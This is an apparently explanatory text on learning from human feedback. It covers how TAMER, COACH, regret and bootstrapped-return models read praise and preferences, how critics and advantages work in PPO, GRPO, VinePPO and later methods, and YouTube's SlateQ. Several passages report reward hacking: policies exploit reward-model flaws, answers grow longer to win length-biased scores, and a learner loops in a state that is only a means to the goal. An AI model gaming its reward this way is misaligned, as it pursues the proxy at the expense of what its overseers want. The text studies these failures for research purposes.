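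The comparison is suggestive, but it involved only one trainer, who was a co-author and knew both methods. It also doesn't isolate the effect of how each method interprets feedback, because COACH had a trace that let the trainer reward minutes of behaviour at once and TAMER had nothing similar. That difference alone could explain why TAMER failed when the ball was used as a lure.

### How fading praise causes unlearning

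After three passes through the A-B-C chain, a TD learner has V(C) = 0.875. If the trainer now stops praising and the software counts silence as zero reward, the TD error is

δ = 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875

With α = 0.5, V(C) falls to about 0.44. An actor trained on this error would proceed from C less often, even though the trainer stopped giving approval only because the learner had learned the correct behavior. COACH receives f = 0, so its policy doesn't change.

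The original TAMER does not learn from silence, so its behavior does not get worse when feedback stops, but weaker praise can still make it worse. MacGlashan and colleagues used rapid presses to teach the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with only a single press, and the robot moved forward.

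Suppose TAMER predicts a human reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving. If the trainer gives +1 for staying, the error is 1 − 5 = −4, and with a learning rate of α = 0.6 the prediction for staying falls to 2.6. Moving now has the higher predicted reward because the trainer praised staying. In COACH, any positive signal makes the praised action more likely. The researchers designed this scenario to show the failure, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary trainers would cause it.

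### Old judgements in Deep COACH

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural-network policies. They report that Deep COACH learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw images with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. Before the feedback began, part of the network learned to compress and reconstruct game images, so the feedback only had to train the remaining layers. Like COACH, the method makes no TD updates.

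Deep COACH stores short stretches of behaviour, each ending with human feedback, and trains on them repeatedly. It reweights the stored actions to allow for changes in the policy, but doesn't change the feedback. In the example with values of 2, 5 and 10, praise for the middle action could remain stored after the learner has mastered the best one. The correct signal would by then be about −5, but Deep COACH would still train on the old praise. Reusing feedback therefore fits badly with the finding that motivated COACH, which is that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

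The learner also always takes its most probable action so that the trainer can see what it has learned, although the theory behind the update assumes that the learner samples actions at random. Arumugam and colleagues accept this mismatch because people found random behaviour hard to judge.

### Which learners tolerate which feedback

People may not always mean the same thing by approval, so a good learner should tolerate several meanings. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compared four algorithms under three types of feedback: the reward for each step, the advantage, and whether the action matched a target policy (1 if it did, 0 if not). Feedback on matching resembles long-run value in that the right action scores highest, but it doesn't show how much worse the other actions are.

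| Learner | Reward | Match with target policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (uses TD updates) | Converges to the best policy | Converges to the target policy | No proof, but did well in a test |
| TAMER (no TD updates) | Fails | Works if it explores enough | Unclear, and had difficulty in a test |
| COACH (no TD updates) | Can settle on a poor policy | Can settle on a poor policy | Should converge |
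| E-COACH (no TD updates) | Converges | Converges | Converges |

COACH ignores the discount factor, which matters when the trainer signals rewards. In one example, the left path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the right path gives 10 immediately. The right path is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

E-COACH, the variant that Shah and colleagues propose, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not let the trace decay. Each action then receives credit for all the discounted feedback that follows it, as in a Monte Carlo method. If the feedback measures advantage, this causes no double-counting, because later advantages average zero when the learner follows its current policy and so add noise but no bias.

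Q-learning has no such guarantee because each change in its policy changes the advantages, which in turn change its estimates. It still did well with advantage feedback in the test, which used a 10 × 10 grid.

The proof for matching feedback assumes that a perfect learner earns 1 at every step forever. The result can fail when an episode ends at the goal. For example, a learner at C that keeps stepping back to B and returning earns alternating rewards of 0 and 1, for a discounted total of about 4.7 at γ = 0.9, while finishing earns 1. All the proofs also assume a trainer who applies one scheme consistently, so they don't cover people like those in the dog experiment.

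### More reward or better decisions

The same ambiguity affects comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula uses two clips' scores to predict which clip people will choose, but it doesn't determine what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by the sum of its rewards, called its partial return, and most later work has done the same.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something other than partial return, the sum of rewards within a clip. In one clip they describe, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes the same danger with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so it has the lower partial return, but most people would presumably prefer it.

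Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best possible. Without discounting or chance events:

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the value of a state if the learner acts optimally from there. In general, regret is the sum over the steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where each term is the negative of the optimal advantage. Regret therefore compares an action with the best available one, whereas COACH compares it with what the learner usually does. In the chain, the steps from A to B and from B to A both have a partial return of 0, but the forward step has a regret of 0 and the backward step has a regret of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171.

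Partial return can also leave out information that a learner needs. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability, and declining it pays 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the learner can't work out from her choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the clips that show the better decision, even when the gamble ends badly. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the set of best policies.

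The regret and partial-return models were tested on the choices of people who had learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After people who had misunderstood the game were excluded, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the probability given to a person's actual choice was typically about 57% for regret, 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret fits the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

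A more convincing result came from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van ended in a better position than it started in. Their choices therefore took account of what could happen after the clip ended, which partial return ignores.

The two models also produced different policies. The researchers fitted each model by supervised learning and then used value iteration to find the best policy, so they made no TD updates. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when trained on about 18 to 90 preferences, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had gathered part of the data solely to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random movement without that data.

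### When a learned advantage passes for a reward

If people judge by regret, systems that assume partial return should be learning the wrong quantity, yet many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The usual training procedure assigns a number to each step so that the sums predict people's choices. If people choose by regret, that number is the optimal advantage, even if the designer calls it a reward.

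Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the best possible return is 0 and only optimal behaviour achieves it. In the chain, each lap between A and B now has a total reward of −0.171. The discount factor does not change the best policy. Planning is also unnecessary, because the learner could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

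A fitted advantage contains errors, however, and comparing clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every step. If all the scores in the chain are 0.2 too high, going on earns 0.2 and stepping back earns 0.029. Pacing is then a positive circuit again, worth about 1.19 from A at γ = 0.9, while finishing is worth only 0.54. A learner that takes the highest-scoring action at each step would still finish.

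Knox and colleagues checked this in small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. Treating the fitted advantage as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the best loop's total score correctly predicted which method did better. The reward-maximising learner avoided ending the task when the total was positive and tried to end it when the total was negative. Adding clips that continue with zero reward after the task ends reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

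Mistaking the fitted advantage for a reward even has a benefit. Q-learning learned faster from it than from the true reward, because the advantage at each step already contained information about the future.

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. Developers usually collect comparisons of single replies and then treat each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the fitted number is a reward, setting γ to 0 is hard to justify, because each reply affects the rest of the conversation. If the number is an optimal advantage, the same code is correct, because choosing the reply with the highest advantage is optimal at any γ. But this interpretation requires raters to foresee how the conversation will go after each reply.

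*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret interpretation of preferences to training. Its method, RePO, scores replies by how far they fall short of the best one available. RePO resembles direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Mistaken beliefs and means treated as ends

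The regret model assumes that people know the best behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which this assumption misleads the learner. A person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right-hand side of a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that has the correct map and assumes she judges by regret will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

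Their alternative score is the bootstrapped return:

sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)

This is an n-step return like those in TD learning, but without discounting and with V standing for what the person believes will follow. The learner fits the reward and V separately. In the example, it attributes the error about the map to V and still assigns the reward to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to their wider preferences, the fitted reward is correct even when people's beliefs are wrong. It is also correct if people judge by partial return.

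In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) later examined what happens if the learner doesn't make this separation. They prove that if people judge single steps by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes they use partial return, the fitted "reward" is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value.

The example has three states. The learner waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round averages 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

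Suppose the fitted reward for the intermediate state is +1 because people approve of it as the way to the goal. Staying there then appears to earn 1 per step, compared with only 21/102 ≈ 0.21 for a full round. This small amount of value mixed into the reward is enough to make the learner stay, and it truly receives −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

This severe result depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the means being easy to repeat. The danger is therefore greatest where a learner can keep doing something people approve of only because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, though they expect similar failures in more complex settings.

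Other recent work changes which policy's future the score includes. The learner in a clip may make a good move and then waste it. In the chain, going on from B has an optimal advantage of 0, but if the learner will give up in C half the time, the move's value falls short of the best possible by 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that earlier work confused these two quantities, and takes account of the policy that produced each clip. *SP3O* (2026) includes future reward by using a form of Q in the score. It assumes that people understand what happens under the policy they are judging, but does not assume that they know the best policy.

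### Changing how people judge

Designers could also influence people to judge in the way the software was designed for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a similar delivery game. Displaying each clip's partial return or regret shifted people's choices towards the displayed quantity, though nobody told them to use it. This isn't a practical method, because calculating either quantity requires already knowing the reward.

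Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked within the same game. In a new game, those taught partial return continued to follow it, but teaching regret had no significant effect. The group taught regret also reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question helped only in some cases.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one are the same decision, so they have the same regret. A person who judges by how much the buyer's prospects actually changed would prefer the winning ticket. The two ways of judging agree when nothing depends on chance, as in most of these experiments, but many real tasks involve chance.

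The software didn't always learn better when people's choices agreed more closely with the assumed model. It learned good behaviour more often from people taught regret than from untrained people. People taught partial return also followed their instructions, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly, possibly because choices based only on the reward within a clip no longer carry information about what comes after it.

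## Estimating cumulative reward token by token in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People usually judge the finished answer, so a 500-token answer involves 500 actions and one approval score. Developers can spread that score over the tokens by training a critic, which estimates after each token how well the finished answer will score, or they can give every token the same credit. Early systems mostly used a critic and many later ones did not, but several research groups returned to critics in 2026.

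### An answer as an episode

In the standard description, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, set out, each answer is an episode:

- The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far.
- The action is the next token, which the model picks from a fixed vocabulary.
- The next state is the old text with the new token added, so nothing about the transition is random.
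- The reward is 0 for every token except the last, which receives the score R for the whole answer.
- The discount factor γ is 1.

When the score represents human approval, it usually comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, because training the language model takes far more scored answers than people could supply.

A discount factor of 1 worked very badly in the maze, where robots walked in circles to collect praise. A language model receives no reward until it finishes its answer, so a loop earns nothing in itself. But if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model still has an incentive to keep writing. The episode ends with the answer, so the return excludes everything the user does afterwards.

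Every token in an answer therefore has the same observed return, R, but the states have different values. V(s) is the average score the model would get if it finished the answer many times from state s. A wrong step in a calculation lowers this average, and a useful idea raises it.

### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and charge the learner for moving away from it. The reward for each token becomes

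rₜ = −β·log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

with R added at the last token. Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the learner picks a token to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives 0.3. The reward for that token is −0.1 × log 2, or about −0.07. If the probabilities were swapped, the reward would be about +0.07. Averaged over the tokens the learner picks, the penalty (the negative of this reward) is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

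The penalty subtracts a little reward, on average, for each further token, so it slightly favours shorter answers, which is the opposite of the effect of a generous trainer's constant. It also gives the learner some reward before the answer ends, so the return from a token is R minus the penalties still to come.

Other methods apply the penalty differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that some add up the penalties and subtract the total from the answer's score, while others put the penalty in the policy's loss function and leave the reward unchanged. Many developers who train models on problems with checkable answers switch the penalty off.

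### The critic in PPO

The classic method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT. The critic is a second copy of the language model whose output layer produces one number per token instead of a choice of words. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, and later projects did the same.

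The reward model scores finished answers and stays fixed while the policy is trained. The critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer. Because the score depends on how well the current policy would complete the answer, the critic's estimates have to change whenever the policy does.

Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the drift penalties.
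3. The critic estimates a value for every state, and the software uses these to calculate an advantage for every token.
4. The policy makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
5. The critic moves its estimates towards the returns.

PPO's own contribution is a limit on the fourth step. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises

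min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability passes 0.12. This lets developers take several steps on one batch of answers without the policy running away from the data.

### Generalised advantage estimation

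The third step needs a way to turn values into advantages, and generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the usual one. It starts from the TD error, which is a one-step estimate of the advantage. For token t, this is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Adding the next error gives a two-step estimate:

δₜ + γ·δₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

The value of the state in between has disappeared, because the first error adds γ·V(sₜ₊₁) and the second subtracts it. In the same way, the sum of k discounted errors is the k-step return minus V(sₜ). Call this estimate A⁽ᵏ⁾. GAE averages the estimates with the same weights as the λ-return:

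Â = (1 − λ)·(A⁽¹⁾ + λ·A⁽²⁾ + λ²·A⁽³⁾ + ...)

The error l steps ahead appears in every estimate that is longer than l steps. Its total weight is (1 − λ)·(λˡ + λˡ⁺¹ + ...), which equals λˡ, so the whole average reduces to

Â = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + ...

Suppose an answer has three tokens and no drift penalty. The critic's values before each token are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the final reward is 1, and γ = 1. The TD errors are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

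| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.3 − 0.095 + 0.5415 ≈ 0.75 | −0.1 + 0.57 = 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 | −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.6 |

At λ = 1 all the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the value of the current state. For the first token, this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The advantage involves no bootstrapping because it no longer includes estimates of later states. The critic serves only as a baseline to subtract from the reward, and a bad baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

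The second token lowered the critic's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, yet at λ = 1 its advantage is +0.5 because the answer happened to succeed. If the critic's estimates are accurate and the reward is either 0 or 1, answers that continue from this token succeed 40% of the time. The token's advantage is then +0.5 in 40% of cases and −0.5 in the other 60%, which averages −0.1. At λ = 1 it takes many answers to approach that average, whereas λ = 0 gives −0.1 from a single answer if the critic's estimates are accurate.

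Answers usually have far more than three tokens, so λ must be chosen carefully. The final TD error, which contains the reward, counts toward the first token's update with a weight of λ raised to the number of steps between them. At λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.6% after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000. The updates for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates, whereas at λ = 1 they use the reward itself.

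PPO therefore uses temporal-difference learning on a language model when λ is below 1. When λ = 1 for the advantages and the critic's targets are complete returns, the method is effectively Monte Carlo, even if the software still calculates TD errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and found that 1 worked best.

### Comparing whole answers instead

If the critic is only a baseline, one that takes less compute might be enough. A language model can answer the same prompt several times, and the average score of those answers estimates the value of the prompt without a critic. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

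Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. RLOO subtracts the average of the other three answers, about 0.37, from the best answer's score, giving it an advantage of about 0.53. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average, 0.5, and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.25, giving the best answer an advantage of about 1.6. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage would be 0.4, which is 3/4 of RLOO's, so the choice of average makes no real difference.

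Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when scores come from a model of human approval. If the four answers scored 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the best one would still get an advantage of about 1.4. A gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the reward model, but GRPO would reinforce that answer almost as strongly as it would with the large gap in the first example. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

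Neither RLOO nor GRPO makes TD updates. Both treat the whole answer as one action and give every token in it the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for nine steps and then makes a mistake, GRPO discourages the nine good steps along with the bad one. To correct this, it relies on other answers in which the same good steps led to success.

The usual GRPO loss averages over each answer's tokens before it averages across answers, so it weights tokens equally only within an answer. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. A long answer that the reward model scores poorly therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short one.

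Laboratories accepted these drawbacks because critics require a lot of computing resources and are awkward to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes of memory. Lambert writes that researchers have not settled on good practice for training a value function from a language model. Group methods also performed well, which raised the question of whether the critic had ever contributed much.

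### How poor the critics were

Kazemnejad and colleagues answered that question by comparing a critic's estimates with the true values. They trained DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They had the model complete each unfinished solution 256 times and used the fraction of correct answers as its true value.

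The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only 65% during training. It often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail and low values to ones almost certain to succeed. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the critic memorised how solutions tend to begin and so estimated poorly for later steps, which vary more.

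This critic was well trained by the usual standard, with an explained variance (the share of variation in returns that its estimates account for) between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well on this measure just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every token of the easy problems and 0.1 for every token of the hard ones explains 64% of the variance without distinguishing between tokens in the same answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes this pattern in PPO critics, which capture differences between answers but not changes within one, and calls it value flattening.

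VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine alternative endings, and their average reward becomes the value of that step. The advantage is then

Â = r + V(s′) − V(s)

which has the form of a TD error at γ = 1. But both values come from complete endings and not from a learned estimate, so VinePPO doesn't bootstrap either. All the tokens in a step share one advantage to save computation.

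These estimates were within 0.05 of the truth 70% to 90% of the time. With only nine endings, an estimate has a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, so the accuracy must come mostly from steps after which success or failure was nearly certain. The estimates were accurate enough for VinePPO to beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets of problems with both models tested. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, about 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and about 3 times as fast with the smaller one.

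Since the PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, this is good evidence that token-level credit is useful and that ordinary critics estimate it poorly. VinePPO's method requires the learner to be able to return to any point in an answer and try again. This is easy with text and an automatic score, because the software only has to feed the unfinished answer back in, but a person who has already reacted can't be returned to an earlier state.

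### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan, Zhong and colleagues argued in *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) that ordinary critics fail because they must produce a value in a single pass through the network. Judging an unfinished proof can take many steps of reasoning, and a network of fixed depth performs only a limited number, however wide it is. They support this with results from complexity theory, which apply to some families of problems but do not show that judging everyday answers is among them.

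Their experiment is more direct. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results at every size varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a value between 0 and 1. The critic's prompt also includes the size and recent success rate of the policy, the model writing the answer, because the right value depends on which model will finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5, a far stronger model, made poor estimates when simply asked for them, with a mean squared error of 0.129, or 0.164 without the information about the policy. The much smaller trained critic had an error of 0.051. Even a model that judges answers well apparently needs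 to learn what a particular policy can do before it can estimate these values accurately.

The critic learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is its estimate and r is the observed final reward. Its target contains no later estimate, so it makes no TD updates. In a test, it chose the best of eight possible continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

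GenAC improved the policy itself only modestly. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for a PPO variant with a pretrained ordinary critic, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. It was the best method on four of the six. Repeated runs showed a clear lead over the PPO variant and GRPO, and GenAC's lead was still growing late in training. But GenAC needed about 2.1 times as much computation per round as standard PPO, so the comparison is better evidence of what an accurate critic can do than of whether it justifies the extra computation.

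### Giving the critic extra information

*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), published in August, makes the critic's task easier rather than making the critic more capable. The policy has to solve a problem without access to the solution, but the critic can be given it. The paper's privileged critic receives either the correct answer or the other answers to the same prompt together with their scores.

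The extra information doesn't bias the policy's updates as long as it doesn't depend on the token that is getting credit. A solution written in advance meets that condition, and so do separately written answers. The rest of the same answer, or its score, would not meet it.

The experiments used 4-billion-parameter models with λ = 1 throughout, so neither the critic nor the advantages bootstrapped. The privileged critic gave the best results in all four experiments, which covered logic puzzles, predicting the behaviour of programs, and Sudoku. The improvement was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a half-filled grid could still be solved. In the programming task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average that GRPO uses, and a critic that was given the other answers and their scores did better than both.

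Their other proposal, TETHER, mixes the two kinds of baseline:

b = (1 − w)·(average score of the other answers) + w·V(s)

The weight w starts at 0, when the critic knows little. After each batch, the software calculates which w would have best predicted the scores and uses a smoothed version for the next batch. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

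Each result comes from only two or three runs. The comparison with group averages also matched the number of answers rather than the total computation, which favours the critics.

Venkatraman and colleagues warn that developers should generally avoid lower values of λ with language models, because the critic's errors then bias the policy. But in their own side experiment on logic puzzles, λ = 0.999888 did significantly better than λ = 1, both with and without privileged information. They chose this value so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would still receive 40% of the final reward's weight. At λ = 0.99, it would receive practically none.

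The warning is right about bias, but a little bias may be worth accepting to reduce noise. Earlier comparisons, including the one DeepSeek reported for its R1 model, mostly set λ = 1 against values such as 0.95, which cut early tokens off from the reward. They show that heavy bootstrapping from a weak critic fails, but they barely test light bootstrapping. Two runs on one set of puzzles aren't conclusive, but they are the best sign so far that temporal-difference learning itself, and not just a better baseline, can help here.

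### A critic that adds up changes

At λ = 1, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in value between them. In the three-token example, the first two advantages are 0.8 and 0.5, and the value rose by 0.3. A critic that gets the direction of that change wrong gives more credit to the wrong token. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training, which is about chance, and 45.9% of the time by the end.

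Their method builds the critic around changes. If the final reward is either 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success are multiplied by how much more common that token is in answers that succeed than in answers that fail. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 takes the odds from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, so the token must be four times as common in successful answers. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions. TPPO's critic accordingly outputs one number for each token, and its value estimate is

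V(sₜ) = σ(f₁ + f₂ + ... + fₜ)

where f₁ to fₜ are the outputs so far and σ is the function that converts log-odds back to a probability. The critic still learns only from whether the whole answer succeeded, without TD updates.

With eight answers per prompt, TPPO raised the average score on mathematics problems from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 35.4% with the smaller model and 38.5% with the larger. TPPO also beat PPO on programming tasks, and it kept its lead when Wang and colleagues changed the λ used for the policy's advantages to 0.95 or to 0. When they set λ to 0, they used whole segments of text as the steps.

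These gains are much larger than GenAC's, but the reason for them is less clear. When the policy was held fixed and both kinds of critic used the same loss, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary critic. That is a small improvement to explain a gain of eight points on mathematics. The accuracy of the advantages' signs improved by 15 to 20 percentage points during training, but restricting the critic's output to between 0 and 1 would by itself prevent many sign errors when the reward is 0 or 1. An ordinary critic with this restriction did better than PPO but worse than TPPO, so adding up the changes seems to help in some way that the direction test measures poorly.

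Developers have also begun to use critics again in longer tasks. *T1* (2026) describes a model that operates a computer through the command line, trained using PPO with a separate full-size critic and γ = λ = 1. This critic, too, serves only as a baseline and does not provide bootstrapped targets.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

GenAC, the privileged critics, TETHER and TPPO all learned from rewards that a program could check. A limited search found no test of any of them with a reward learned from human preferences, and some of their advantages may not carry over. TPPO's derivation needs a reward of 0 or 1. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down would fit, but a reward model's graded score is not a probability. A question about how to comfort a friend has no correct answer to give a privileged critic, although the critic could still be given other replies and their scores.

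The nearest evidence comes from *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which trained a dialogue assistant on the scores of a reward model that was often wrong. It added losses that kept the critic's internal representation close to ordinary language, and a bottleneck that limited how much detail from the text could reach the critic's estimate. The critic's targets combine observed rewards with later value estimates, so the system as described uses temporal-difference learning.

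OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in the evaluation. Under the noisy reward, ordinary PPO and GRPO both collapsed, with final average scores of 40.1% and 36.2%, while the assistant with the modified critic finished at 83.8%. Zhu and colleagues also report that this assistant improved from 85.9% to 88.1%. If these figures use the same measure, it peaked during training and ended slightly below where it began, so the modified critic mainly prevented a collapse.

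Much of the collapse came from answer length. PPO's and GRPO's answers grew steadily longer because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, while the modified system's answers stayed the same length. PPO also had a critic, so having one was not enough to prevent this.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a strong critic can correct a noisy reward. This is plausible for random errors, which a critic averages out over many answers, but less so for consistent ones. If a reward model always overrates long answers, an accurate critic will predict the high scores they receive. And at λ = 1, a critic can change only how noisy the policy's updates are, not which reward they maximise. The stable lengths must then have another cause. The bottleneck may have prevented the critic from fully learning the reward model's bias, and with λ below 1 its estimates would then have pulled the policy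 away from the reward it was nominally maximising. In that case the critic helped because its errors offset some of the reward model's bias, and a more accurate critic would not have helped in this way.

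## Estimating approval across many turns and visits

Training a language model on scores for single answers treats each answer as a complete episode. But a user may need several answers to finish a task, and a person who watches videos on a website may come back hundreds of times. If the return covers all those answers or visits, a learner that waits for the full return can't learn from today's visit for weeks, and by then the designers may have replaced the policy it was using. With bootstrapping, the learner can update as soon as the user comes back, using its estimate of the return from the new visit onward in place of the rewards still to come.

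### Valuing a list of videos

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to YouTube's homepage with a method called SlateQ. YouTube's recommender had been scoring each video partly by the immediate engagement it was expected to bring, such as viewing time. SlateQ replaced that score with an estimate of cumulative engagement over several days and kept the system's other predictions.

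The difficulty is that the homepage shows a list, so the learner's action is a whole list. There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to pick 10 videos from 300 candidates, and no log could cover them. SlateQ avoids valuing lists directly by making two assumptions: the user picks at most one video from each list, and what happens afterwards depends only on the video picked. The value of a list L is then an average of the values of its videos:

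Q(s, L) = Σ P(i | s, L)·Q̄(s, i), over every i in L

P(i | s, L) is the probability that the user picks video i, and Q̄(s, i) is the expected return once the user picks it. Picking nothing counts as an option. The recommender already predicted clicks, so SlateQ could set each video's probability to its share of the list's total appeal.

Suppose a list has room for two videos.

| Option | Appeal | Value if picked |
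|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 10 |
| Z | 1 | 8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

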